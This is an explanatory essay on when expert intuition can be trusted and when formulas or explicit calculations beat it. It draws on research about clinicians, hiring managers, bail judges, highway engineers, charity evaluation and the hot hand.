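Analysis can even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read a list of everything visible in the picture, including details that didn't matter. Dermatologists and family doctors did worse with the list, probably because it distracted them from the signs they normally pick out.

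Many experts use both intuition and reasoning. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* describes how specialists in acute medicine decide intuitively where patients should go, then check that decision by reasoning. The research did not examine how often these doctors are right.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Klein had spent his career studying experts' successes, and Daniel Kahneman had spent his studying people's mistakes. They worked together for about six years to find out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust. They subtitled their paper "a failure to disagree", although Klein later wrote in *Conversations With Kahneman* that "we disagreed all the time". They did agree on two conditions for trusting an intuition.

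First, the situation must offer signs that reliably go with the outcome. The strength of this connection is called cue validity. A burning building very probably gives some warning before it collapses, and a baby with an infection probably changes in some way before the obvious symptoms appear. But there is unlikely to be any public sign that a share is about to rise, because investors who noticed it would already have bought the share and pushed up its price. Cue validity doesn't have to be perfect, since a poker player can learn to recognise good bets even though many of them lose.

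Second, the person must have had enough chance to learn the signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Unless both conditions are met, Kahneman and Klein say, an accurate intuition can only be luck. They don't count feeling sure as a third condition, since people can feel just as sure of an intuition that isn't based on skill.

It is easy to overestimate how well an expert meets the second condition, because a person can have years of experience and very little useful feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" learning environments, where feedback is prompt and accurate, from "wicked" ones, where it is missing or misleading. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century doctor who was often right about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. Every new case made him more confident, but he was giving patients the disease himself by examining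 their tongues with his fingers and not washing his hands in between.

Incomplete feedback can also mislead. Suppose that 70 of 100 applicants would do well in a job, and a manager hires the 20 with the firmest handshakes. If handshakes don't predict job performance, about 14 of the 20 will do well. The manager sees a 70% success rate and concludes that her method works. To learn otherwise, she would need to know that about 56 of the 80 people she turned away would also have done well. The used-car mechanic may have the same problem. When she advises against a car and the buyer walks away, she may never hear whether it broke down.

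The two conditions explain fairly well why some professionals develop reliable intuitions and others don't.

| Judgement | Cue validity | Feedback | Does the intuition deserve trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire commander: will this house collapse? | High | Immediate and obvious | Yes, in familiar kinds of building |
| Neonatal nurse: does this baby have an infection? | High | Blood tests, soon afterwards | Yes |
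| Weather forecaster: will it rain tomorrow? | High | Every day | Yes |
| Clinical psychologist: what will this patient do in a few years? | Low | Late, unclear or missing | Not much |
| Recruiter: will this applicant do well? | Low | Only about those hired | Not much |
| Stock picker: will this share beat the market? | Close to zero | Frequent, but mostly luck | No |
| Political expert: what will happen in ten years? | Close to zero | Slow and open to argument | No |

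Weather forecasters are the model case of experts whose intuition deserves trust. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about fifteen years collecting experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such forecasting is impossible. They ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls.

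The table lists judgements, not just professions, because the same person can be good at one judgement and bad at another. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations. He found real expertise in some, including livestock judges, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance in others, including stockbrokers, court judges and psychiatrists. Nurses, doctors and auditors showed both. An auditor may be good at judging whether customers' debts are recorded correctly but bad at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is typical.

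This may help explain the mixed results on doctors' gut feelings. Family doctors see coughs and fevers all the time, but they see a child with a serious infection so rarely that they get few chances to learn what one looks like. That may be why experienced doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors' in Belgium.

But people don't have to learn everything from their own cases. Larrick and Feiler point out that medical students start from the findings of thousands of earlier studies, and that pilots can practise rare emergencies in a simulator. Such training can make up for poor feedback at work, provided that somebody has identified which signs are valid.

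### The case for formulas

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that had compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple formulas. The predicted outcomes included success at college and violent behaviour. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every study.

Later reviews support him. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues compared the two methods across 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with little difference in the other 65. On average, the formulas were only about 10% more accurate. The advantage can be larger in hiring. In 2013 Nathan Kuncel and colleagues found that when experts combined information about applicants in their heads, their ratings correlated at 0.28 with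 later job performance. When a formula combined the same kinds of information, the correlation was 0.44.

One advantage of formulas when the signs are weak is that they can draw on far more cases than a person can remember. Suppose that 25% of cars with a certain kind of rust break down within three months, compared with 15% of other cars. A mechanic who has followed 20 cars of each kind should expect five breakdowns among the rusty cars and three among the others. But she has a 27% chance of seeing no more breakdowns among the rusty cars than among the others, and so learning nothing or the wrong lesson. Someone with records of 1,000 cars of each kind is almost certain to find the difference.

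The other advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same answer to the same case, while people often don't. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula to imitate their judgements as closely as possible. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It applied the same weights every time, while the clinician's weights varied from patient to patient.

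In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that a formula doesn't need carefully chosen weights. He put every sign on the same scale, decided whether each should raise or lower the prediction, and added them up. He compared this method with others using data on Goldberg's patients and on graduate students whose grades people had tried to predict. The figures are correlations with the true outcome.

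| Method | Patients' diagnoses | Students' grades |
|---|---|---|
| Average human judge | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Formula that imitates the judge | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Simple sum with equal weights | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Formula fitted to past cases, tried on new ones | 0.46 | 0.57 |

For the students, equal weights did slightly better than weights fitted to the data, which can happen when there are few past cases to fit. Dawes still saw a need for experts to decide which signs to look at and what counts in a person's favour. He thought they were good at this but bad at combining the signs into an overall judgment.

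Psychologists have an equation that separates these abilities. It gives the correlation between a judge's answers and the outcomes:

accuracy = *M* × *V* × *S* + *X* × √(1 − *V*²) × √(1 − *S*²)

*V* is cue validity, or how well the best weighted sum of the signs predicts the outcome. *S* is the judge's consistency, or how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's own answers. *M* is how closely the two sums' predictions agree. *X* measures whether the judge knows something that neither sum includes.

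Suppose *V* is 0.5, and *M* and *S* are both 0.8. If *X* is 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.32. A formula imitating the judge removes the inconsistency and reaches 0.40, and the best formula reaches 0.50. If the judge has some extra knowledge, so that *X* is 0.2, accuracy rises to 0.42, which is better than the imitation but worse than the best formula. The judge needs an *X* of about 0.35 to match the best formula.

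Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding from such results that people are stupid. The studies mostly concern outcomes that are hard to predict, and the formulas are often wrong too, just less often than the experts. When feedback is good, people usually find any strong, simple signs that exist. Formulas also need many similar past cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that don't change, and nobody had a formula to test against Klein's fire commanders.

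### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and we then learn that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick with the 90%, because the formula doesn't account for broken legs, which are too rare to appear in the data.

The hard part is telling a broken leg from an ordinary reason for doubt. The formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go, so evidence makes him more likely to stay at home only if it is more than nine times as probable when he stays as when he goes. A broken leg easily meets this standard. But suppose we notice only that he looks tired, which is twice as common before evenings at home as before evenings out. This is a reason for doubt, and it lowers the odds to 4.5 to 1, but the chance that he will go is still 82%, so anyone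 who predicted that he would stay at home because he looked tired would usually be wrong.

An expert needs stronger evidence to overrule a more accurate formula. If the formula is right 80% of the time, the evidence against its answer needs a likelihood ratio above 4 to justify reversing it. If the formula is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be above 19. Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust argued in 1989 that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula do so too often.

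### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied what happens when managers can overrule a formula when hiring. Fifteen firms had introduced an online test for applicants to simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, based on answers that had predicted success in the past. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after the test was introduced.

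The firms wanted people who would stay, since half of those who left did so within 99 days and new workers spent several weeks in paid training. Workers stayed longer after a firm introduced the test. But they left sooner if the manager who hired them often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while passing over a green one. Among managers at the same location, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% to 7% shorter stays.

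Hoffman and colleagues checked whether the managers who made many exceptions just had weaker green applicants to choose from. They looked at applicants whom a manager passed over at first and hired in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed 12% longer than those reds. Greens stayed only 4% longer than yellows hired ahead of them, a difference small enough to be chance. Managers also didn't seem to be giving up long stays in return for faster workers. In the firms that measured output per hour, the researchers found no sign that exceptions improved it.

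The data did not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant declined one. The managers also had little chance to develop good intuitions, because they generally didn't supervise the people they hired. A manager who hires for more complex jobs and works with her recruits every day might have more to add to a test.

### Judges who overrule a bail formula

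Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that a few people improve on a formula. They studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges were to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A formula added up points for facts such as age and past arrests, and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled it in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

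A judge who releases fewer people than the formula may simply be stricter, which isn't a mistake in prediction. So Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared each judge with the formula at the same release rate. Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, but the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate what would have happened if the formula had decided, by looking at how misconduct changed as judges released more people.

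On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the formula's would have, an increase of about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the formula, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule.

The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the formula. With 62 judges, we would expect a few to look good by luck, but Angelova and colleagues allowed for this. They also found differences in how the judges decided. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, which the formula left out. The worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. After someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the worse judges also became more likely to detain other low-risk defendants.

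The better judges had no more experience than the rest, which fits the idea that experience without good feedback teaches little. A judge never learns how a detained defendant would have behaved. However, far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. So we can learn little from the study about what a judge could find out by talking to a defendant. The judges' reliance on reports also means that much of what the better judges used was already on paper, and a future formula might include some of it.

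A court could let only the best judges overrule the formula, but it would first have to identify them. The judges in the study averaged about 610 cases each and overruled the formula in about 110 of them. That is a far longer record than most employers have for a manager, yet the researchers still needed an unusual design to distinguish a judge's skill from strictness.

### Familiar-looking problems

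Even a skilled expert can meet a problem that only looks familiar. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel frame has unexpectedly lost its heat protection. The commander's experience comes from buildings whose frames were still protected, so the fire may look ordinary until the building fails. Vidulich and Tsang mention Asiana Airlines flight 214, which crashed after its pilots, who had 26,000 flight hours between them, didn't recognise that their approach to the runway was outside the safety limits. Researchers who analysed the accident suggested that pilots who train mostly on typical events may not recognise unusual ones.

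In other cases, the situation is familiar but the question is new. A financial analyst may be good at judging what a company is worth, because earnings and competition are informative signs. Whether its shares will rise is a different question, since the price already reflects what other analysts know. The analyst uses the same knowledge to answer both and may not notice that the question has changed.

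Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, argues that expertise can do harm when a problem looks like those the expert knows but has different causes. A novice is cautious, while an expert sees familiar terms and patterns, applies the methods that usually work, and feels no doubt that would prompt a check. Thinking harder may not help, because the expert will reason from the same mistaken assumptions. Mars predicts that experts will do worse than novices on such problems.

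This is plausible, but Mars presents no new data, and some of the older evidence supports it only weakly. For example, Tetlock's political experts did about as well as newspaper readers, not worse, and Kahneman and Klein explain this by arguing that nobody can forecast such events. A proper test would give experts and novices the same misleading problems, with checkable answers.

Kahneman and Klein disagree about how often experts go beyond their expertise. Klein thinks real experts are often good at noticing when a case doesn't fit, and cites engineers and weather forecasters who refuse to answer questions outside their field. Kahneman gives more weight to professionals who don't notice. The professionals' jobs may explain the difference, since an engineer finds out if a bridge cracks, but a therapist may never hear that a long-term prediction was wrong.

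Other people can often check whether an expert's experience applies to a new case. If the mechanic has judged petrol cars for twenty years and now dislikes the sound of an electric one, we can ask how many electric cars she has heard and whether she learned what happened to them. If she has heard very few, her record with petrol cars is a reason to have the electric one inspected, but not to give her prediction the earlier likelihood ratio of 8.

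Klein's "premortem" lets a team make a similar check on its own plan. The members imagine that the plan has already failed disastrously, and each takes two minutes to write down why. Research suggests that people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain than when they ask what might go wrong. Kahneman and Klein recommend the method, partly because it gives people with doubts a reason to voice them.

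## When does quick judgement beat explicit calculation?

The formulas that predict better than clinicians and recruiters do come from records of many past cases, and researchers have tested them. Most people answering a question have no such formula. They can either make a quick judgement or do their own untested calculation.

Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, compared quick judgement with explicit calculation by asking students for the size of an object. Twenty-eight students judged it by eye, with the usual clues to distance in view. Another group of 27, which included some of the same people, had to calculate the size from measurements given in an exam question. The correct answer was 8 cm both times.

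The students who judged by eye gave an average answer of 8.95 cm. None was far from the correct answer, 8 cm, but exactly correct answers were no more common than near misses. Of the 27 who calculated, 13 got exactly 8 cm, but the others' errors raised the group's average to 14.7 cm and made its answers more than ten times as spread out on a logarithmic scale as those judged by eye. Some answered 16 cm, the correct answer to a different question, about the size of the object's image at the eye. The worst calculation was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. When Brunswik had someone judge sizes by eye in everyday surroundings, the worst errors were three- or fourfold.

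Brunswik thought visual perception avoids huge errors because it combines many clues to distance. No clue is fully reliable, but the others usually outweigh a misleading one. A calculation uses a few exact numbers in a fixed order. He compared calculation to a train passing through a series of junctions, where one wrong switch sends it smoothly to the wrong place. He also warned that his two tasks might not be typical, since in some conditions perception goes wildly wrong and reasoning does not.

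The pattern of someone's errors may reveal more about how they reached an answer than their response time does. Collsiöö (2024) found that errors helped distinguish intuitive from analytic judgement, but did not find the slower responses that one hypothesis predicted.

Whether quick judgement or calculation is better depends on the consequences of an error. A carpenter can't use a shelf that is nearly the right length, so he should measure. A nurse working out a drug dose also needs an exact answer, but a tenfold error could kill the patient, so she should calculate the dose and then check that the amount in the syringe looks reasonable.

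### Highway engineers and a stray minus sign

Many comparisons between intuition and calculation favour calculation because researchers apply a correct formula to correct data without error and use the result as the standard. Intuition can at best equal it. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues instead compared people's intuitions with the same people's calculations in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984). They published the comparison as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987).

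Twenty-one highway engineers assessed 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for attractiveness, safety and capacity. They did this first from film of the roads, then from bar graphs of each road's features, and finally by writing a formula. The researchers checked the answers against ratings by 91 members of the public, seven years of accident records and the standard procedure in a highway manual.

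| Quality | Engineers who did better from film or graphs than with their own formula |
|---|---|
| Capacity | 11 of 20 |
| Safety | 11 of 21 |
| Attractiveness | 3 of 21 |

Hammond and colleagues rightly concluded that calculation is not always the most accurate method, but each engineer had two chances to beat his formula, one with the film and one with the graphs. If the three methods had been equally accurate, either the film or the graphs would have been best for about two in three engineers, or 14 of the 21. By that measure, the formulas did slightly better than the other methods on capacity and safety, and much better on attractiveness. They may also have benefited from coming last, after the engineers had thought about the same roads twice.

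On capacity and safety, the formulas produced both the best results and the worst. One engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and its answers correlated at −0.57 with the true capacities. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller slip, the correlation rose to 0.88, which took him from last place to first. Another engineer meant to give the less important features a weight of 0.08 in his safety formula but wrote 0.8. His answers were wrong by 44 on average, on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32. The engineers made such errors less often when judging from film or graphs.

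The engineers made slips in all three kinds of formula, but the slips mattered least for attractiveness. Hammond and colleagues correlated each faulty formula's answers with those of a corrected version. The median correlation was 0.997 for attractiveness, 0.72 for safety and 0.67 for capacity. Most of the attractiveness formulas just added up the weighted features of the road, so a wrong weight did little harm, while the capacity formulas tended to be more complicated.

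No engineer had ever written a formula for a road's attractiveness, and they added up the features because they could think of nothing else to do. Adding turned out to match how the public had rated the roads. The formulas then beat the engineers' own impressions because they applied the same weights every time, which is also why a formula imitating a clinician usually beats the clinician.

Hammond expected people to do best when their way of thinking suited the task. He thought intuition suits tasks with many overlapping signs, all visible at once, and no known rule for combining them, while calculation suits tasks with a few measured quantities and an accepted rule. The capacity results fitted this idea, but the attractiveness results were the opposite of what he expected.

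### Why a careful calculation can lose

A calculation done correctly can still be less accurate than a cruder method if it has to estimate too much from too little data. Suppose a garage wants to predict the average yearly repair bill for each of ten car models. The true averages are typically $100 above or below an overall average of $500, and individual cars' bills are typically $300 above or below their model's average. For each model, the garage can use the average bill for that model's cars in its records, or the average for all its cars.

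Statisticians divide the error of such methods into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that would remain however many cars the garage had recorded. Variance is the error that comes from which cars happen to be in the records. With four cars of each model, the model's own average has no bias and a variance of 300²/4, or 22,500, so it is typically wrong by $150. The average of all 40 cars has a bias of about $100 for each model but a variance of only 300²/40, or 2,250. Its average squared error is 100² + 2,250, or 12,250, so it is typically wrong by $111.

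| Cars of each model in the records | Error using the model's own average | Error using the average of all cars | Error using the best blend of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $150 | $111 | $95 |
| 25 | $60 | $102 | $53 |

The garage does better to ignore the model when there are four cars of each, and to take it into account when there are 25. A blend works best in both cases, with the model's own average given about a third of the weight for four cars and three-quarters for 25.

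The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that people often do well by ignoring information. His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger. They check the most reliable sign first, such as whether one of them is the national capital. If it distinguishes the cities, they answer and stop. Otherwise they check the next most reliable sign, such as whether either city has a top-division football team.

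In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on 20 such questions, including ones about house prices and school drop-out rates. They set up each method on half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Signs used per answer | Right on the first half | Right on the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting signs for and against | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
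| Weighted sum fitted to the data | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

The weighted sum did best on the cases the researchers had fitted it to and worst on the new ones. It was overfitted, meaning that some of the patterns it reflected in the first half of the cases were due to chance.

Critics reply that an ordinary weighted sum is a weak benchmark. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best and simple counting are extreme cases of Bayesian methods, in which the prior is so strong that no data can change it. In their simulations, methods with a moderately strong prior did better than either the simple rules or the ordinary weighted sum. The garage's blend did best for the same reason. Giving weak evidence a small weight is better than throwing it away, provided that someone can work out the right weight.

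Using take-the-best also requires knowing which signs are most reliable, and somebody has to learn that from data or experience. The method is itself an explicit procedure, so its success supports simple calculations over complicated ones, and supports hunches only indirectly. People's quick judgements may resemble it, but in experiments by Ben Newell and David Shanks, many people kept paying for more signs after finding one that settled the question.

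### Splitting the money equally

In the 1950s the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to calculate the mix of investments that gives the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. When he invested his own pension contributions, he put half in shares and half in bonds, later explaining that he had wanted to minimise his future regret.

In 2009 the finance researchers Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of calculating the best mix of investments with the rule of splitting money equally among all the assets. Across seven sets of data, none of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split. With 25 assets, the standard calculation requires estimates of 25 average returns, 25 levels of risk and 300 correlations. If an asset has had high returns by luck in the past few years, the calculation puts a lot of money into it. DeMiguel and colleagues estimated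 that the standard calculation would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50.

Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the problem was the data, not the calculation. Researchers had typically estimated future returns from the previous five or ten years, which few sensible investors would do. When Kritzman and colleagues used longer records, or simply assumed plausible returns, the calculated mixes usually beat the equal split. Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou (2011) found that combining the equal split with calculated mixes generally worked better than using either alone.

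The equal split also depends on a sensible choice of investments. Someone who divides their savings equally among 25 oil companies has followed the rule but could still lose most of the money if the oil price falls.

### The best of many estimates

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when people calculate the value of several options and choose the highest, that option will usually turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average.

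In one example, three projects are all worth exactly 0, and the estimate for each has a standard deviation of 1, so it is typically wrong by about 1 in either direction. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate is likely to pick one whose estimate is too high. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so they should expect the project to fall short of its estimate by that much. With 30 such projects, the expected shortfall is about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

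The disappointment shrinks if the projects actually differ in value. Suppose the middle project is worth 0, the best is worth some amount more, and the worst is worth the same amount less.

| Gap in true value between one project and the next | Chance of choosing the best project | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

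These figures come from Smith and Winkler's correction (2007). In their original article, they gave the disappointment in the second row as 0.22, less than half the corrected figure, because of an error in their simulation that a consultant noticed.

People who judge by feel have this problem too. If an editor reads 30 manuscripts and publishes the one that impressed her most, her impression of it was probably too favourable, for the same reason. She may even be worse off than someone with a spreadsheet, because nobody can see how noisy her impressions are.

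If all the estimates are equally reliable, and we know nothing else about the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though we should expect less from it than its estimate suggests. But if some estimates are much rougher than others, the highest is likely to be one of the rough ones, and a different option may be the better choice.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to start with a prior for the value of each option and treat the estimate as evidence. A statistician co-wrote an article with a similar Bayesian approach a year after theirs, and reports in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that other researchers have cited it only three times in 20 years. The lecture *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025) objects that we may have no good way of finding the probabilities the remedy requires.

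### How far to trust a calculated value

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, applied the same remedy to charity in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Some donors estimate how much good a charity does per dollar by multiplying several rough guesses, then give to the charity with the highest estimate. Karnofsky objected that this method treats a wild guess and a careful measurement alike.

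He compared it to choosing a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A beer-rating website avoided this mistake by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. If we did the same with the restaurants, the new one would score 3.97 and the old one 4.70. The website didn't justify choosing ten, and Karnofsky believed that its rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

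For charities, he suggested a weighted average of the prior and the calculated value. If both have bell-shaped (normal) distributions, Bayes' rule weights each by 1 divided by its squared standard deviation:

corrected value = (prior/*s*² + calculated value/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the prior, which measures how much charities vary, and *e* is the standard deviation of the calculation's error. Suppose charities of this kind do 1 unit of good per dollar on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and we calculate that one of them does 10.

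| Standard deviation of the error | Weight on the prior | Weight on the calculation | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 80% | 8.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5.5 |
| 3 | 90% | 10% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 1.1 |

With an error of 3, a calculated value of 10 should be corrected to 1.9. A second charity with a calculated value of 4 and an error of 0.5 would have a corrected value of 3.4, so it would be the better choice despite its lower calculated value.

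Karnofsky also used the formula to answer a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm some enormous number of people with magic powers if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number is large enough, the expected value of paying still seems high. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim has a value of *X* and a standard error of *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which falls from 0.10 when *X* is 10 to 0.01 when *X* is 100, so a more extravagant claim should count for less.

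That conclusion depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, extreme values are almost impossible. If a few charities are hundreds of times better than average, we need a prior that makes extreme values more probable, and we should discount a high estimate less.

In the example of the calculated 10, a value at least that high would come up less than once in a billion times if the prior and an error of 1 were both right. Anyone who got it should suspect that they underestimated how much charities vary, or how large the calculation's error is, before settling on 5.5. With an error of 3, such a value would come up about once in 450 times, so the correction to 1.9 is easier to accept.

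Karnofsky thought people can rarely make this correction with a formula, because they seldom know either standard deviation. He said he trusted his intuitions about such cases more than his own mathematical framework. His argument shows that a donor who feels doubtful about a spectacular estimate may be responding sensibly to how rough it is. But a donor's intuition may also discount a good estimate too heavily, especially if the charity works on something unfamiliar.

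His suspicion of precise-looking estimates soon proved justified. *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that GiveWell found major problems in one of the most prominent sources of estimates for foreign aid. Spreadsheet errors had made a programme to treat children for parasitic worms look about 100 times as cost-effective as it should have.

### The hot hand

People sometimes give up an intuition because it contradicts a calculation that later turns out to be wrong. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky asked 100 basketball fans whether a player is more likely to score after making his last two or three shots than after missing them, and 91 said yes. The researchers then had 26 college players take about 100 shots each. On average, the players scored only about three percentage points more often after three hits in a row than after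 three misses, a difference that could easily have been chance. The researchers concluded that the "hot hand" was an illusion, and it became a textbook example of people seeing patterns in randomness.

The economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that this comparison was biased against the hot hand. The bias is easiest to see with a fair coin. Suppose many people each toss one three times. Each person looks at the tosses that came straight after a head and writes down what share of them were heads. All eight sequences are equally likely.

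| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of these that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0% |
| TTH | 0 | – |
| TTT | 0 | – |

The six shares average 42%, although the coin is fair. If we count tosses instead of sequences, 4 of the 8 that follow a head are heads, or half. The average of the shares is lower because heads that follow heads tend to bunch in the same sequence. HHH contains two of them but counts only once, the same as THT, which has just one tail that follows a head.

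The bias is smaller in longer sequences but larger for longer streaks. A player who takes 100 shots, each with a 50% chance of going in, should expect a success rate of about 46% after three hits in a row and about 54% after three misses. A player without a hot hand should therefore look about eight percentage points worse after hits than after misses, but Gilovich and colleagues had expected no difference. Once Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the advantage in the original data rose from three percentage points to more than ten.

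So the fans were probably right that the hot hand exists, and most experts were wrong for three decades. But the fans may have exaggerated it. On average, they expected a player who makes half his shots to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss, a difference of 19 points based on a single shot. The players in the experiment had nobody guarding them. In a real game, opponents may guard a successful player more closely, and he may attempt harder shots, so it is hard to tell how much the hot hand matters there.

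The calculation had seemed so straightforward that hardly anyone checked it. Fans who had watched thousands of games had some tacit evidence against its conclusion, and that evidence deserved more weight than it got. But the same fans would probably have been just as sure of a streak in a series of coin tosses, where the calculation is right.

### Distraction, jam and unanswerable questions

One popular argument for intuition has not held up well. In 2006 the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues gave people facts about four imaginary cars. Some people then thought about the cars for four minutes, while others were distracted with anagrams. When there were 12 facts about each car, most of the distracted people chose the best one, and most of those who had deliberated did not. Dijksterhuis concluded that people should leave complicated decisions to "unconscious thought".

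Even if the result is accepted, the experiment put deliberation at a disadvantage, because people had to think about 48 facts from memory. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable, and found no advantage for distraction. They also reviewed earlier experiments and found that the advantage appeared only in studies too small to be reliable. Someone choosing between complicated options would do better to write down the facts than to distract themselves with anagrams.

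There is limited evidence that people can think too much about their preferences. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked from very good to poor. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts (a correlation of 0.55), but those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggested that people write down whichever reasons are easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their ratings to fit.

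A later experiment by Wilson and colleagues is more relevant because it measured people's satisfaction with their choices rather than their agreement with experts. Students chose a poster to take home, and some wrote down their reasons first. A few weeks later, those who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters on average. Both studies concern matters of taste, where a person's first reaction is a large part of what they are trying to judge, so they don't give us a reason to stop analysing decisions such as which mortgage to take.

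Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, found something similar in language models. He gave seven models 31 multiple-choice questions for which he counted "cannot be determined" as the right answer. They chose it 77.1% of the time when told to answer directly, 66.5% when told to reason in up to three steps, and 62.1% when told to reason with no limit on length. On control questions with definite answers, reasoning made almost no difference.

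The drop was large in three mid-sized models, and the two most capable ones showed a weaker tendency in the same direction. The two weakest models showed no drop, and one of them did better with reasoning. All seven are well behind the models of late 2026. All 31 questions had the same right answer, so a model that always refused to commit itself would have got a perfect score. Twenty of the questions were forecasts, and reasoning to a best guess about the future isn't always a mistake.

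### Breaking a question into parts

Calculation helps most when a person has almost no feel for the answer. Suppose someone wants to know how many litres of coffee a country drinks in a year. Their immediate guess could easily be wrong by a factor of 10. But they may know the population, the share of people who drink coffee and how much each drinker has, each to within a factor of about 2. If those three errors are independent, they will partly cancel, and the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power of √3).

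By the same arithmetic, if the person's immediate guess was already accurate to within a factor of 2, multiplying three rough numbers would give a worse estimate.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies in which people had estimated quantities either directly or in parts. Estimating in parts improved accuracy on nine problems with very large and unfamiliar answers, but not on six with more ordinary answers. They then tested 280 people on ten new problems. Estimating in parts again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain, but otherwise it often made estimates less accurate.

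The errors in the parts may not cancel. Someone enthusiastic about a project will tend to overestimate the number of customers, the price they will pay and how often they will buy. If each figure is 50% too high, their product is more than three times the true figure. People can also leave out a part, as when a couple adds up the cost of a new kitchen and forgets the electrician.

A quick guess is a useful check on a calculation if it is made first, so that the result can't influence the guess. If the two answers are close, each gives some support to the other. If the calculated answer is 50 times higher, either the guess is poor or the working contains a mistake, and checking for a misplaced decimal point or a stray minus sign takes only a few minutes.
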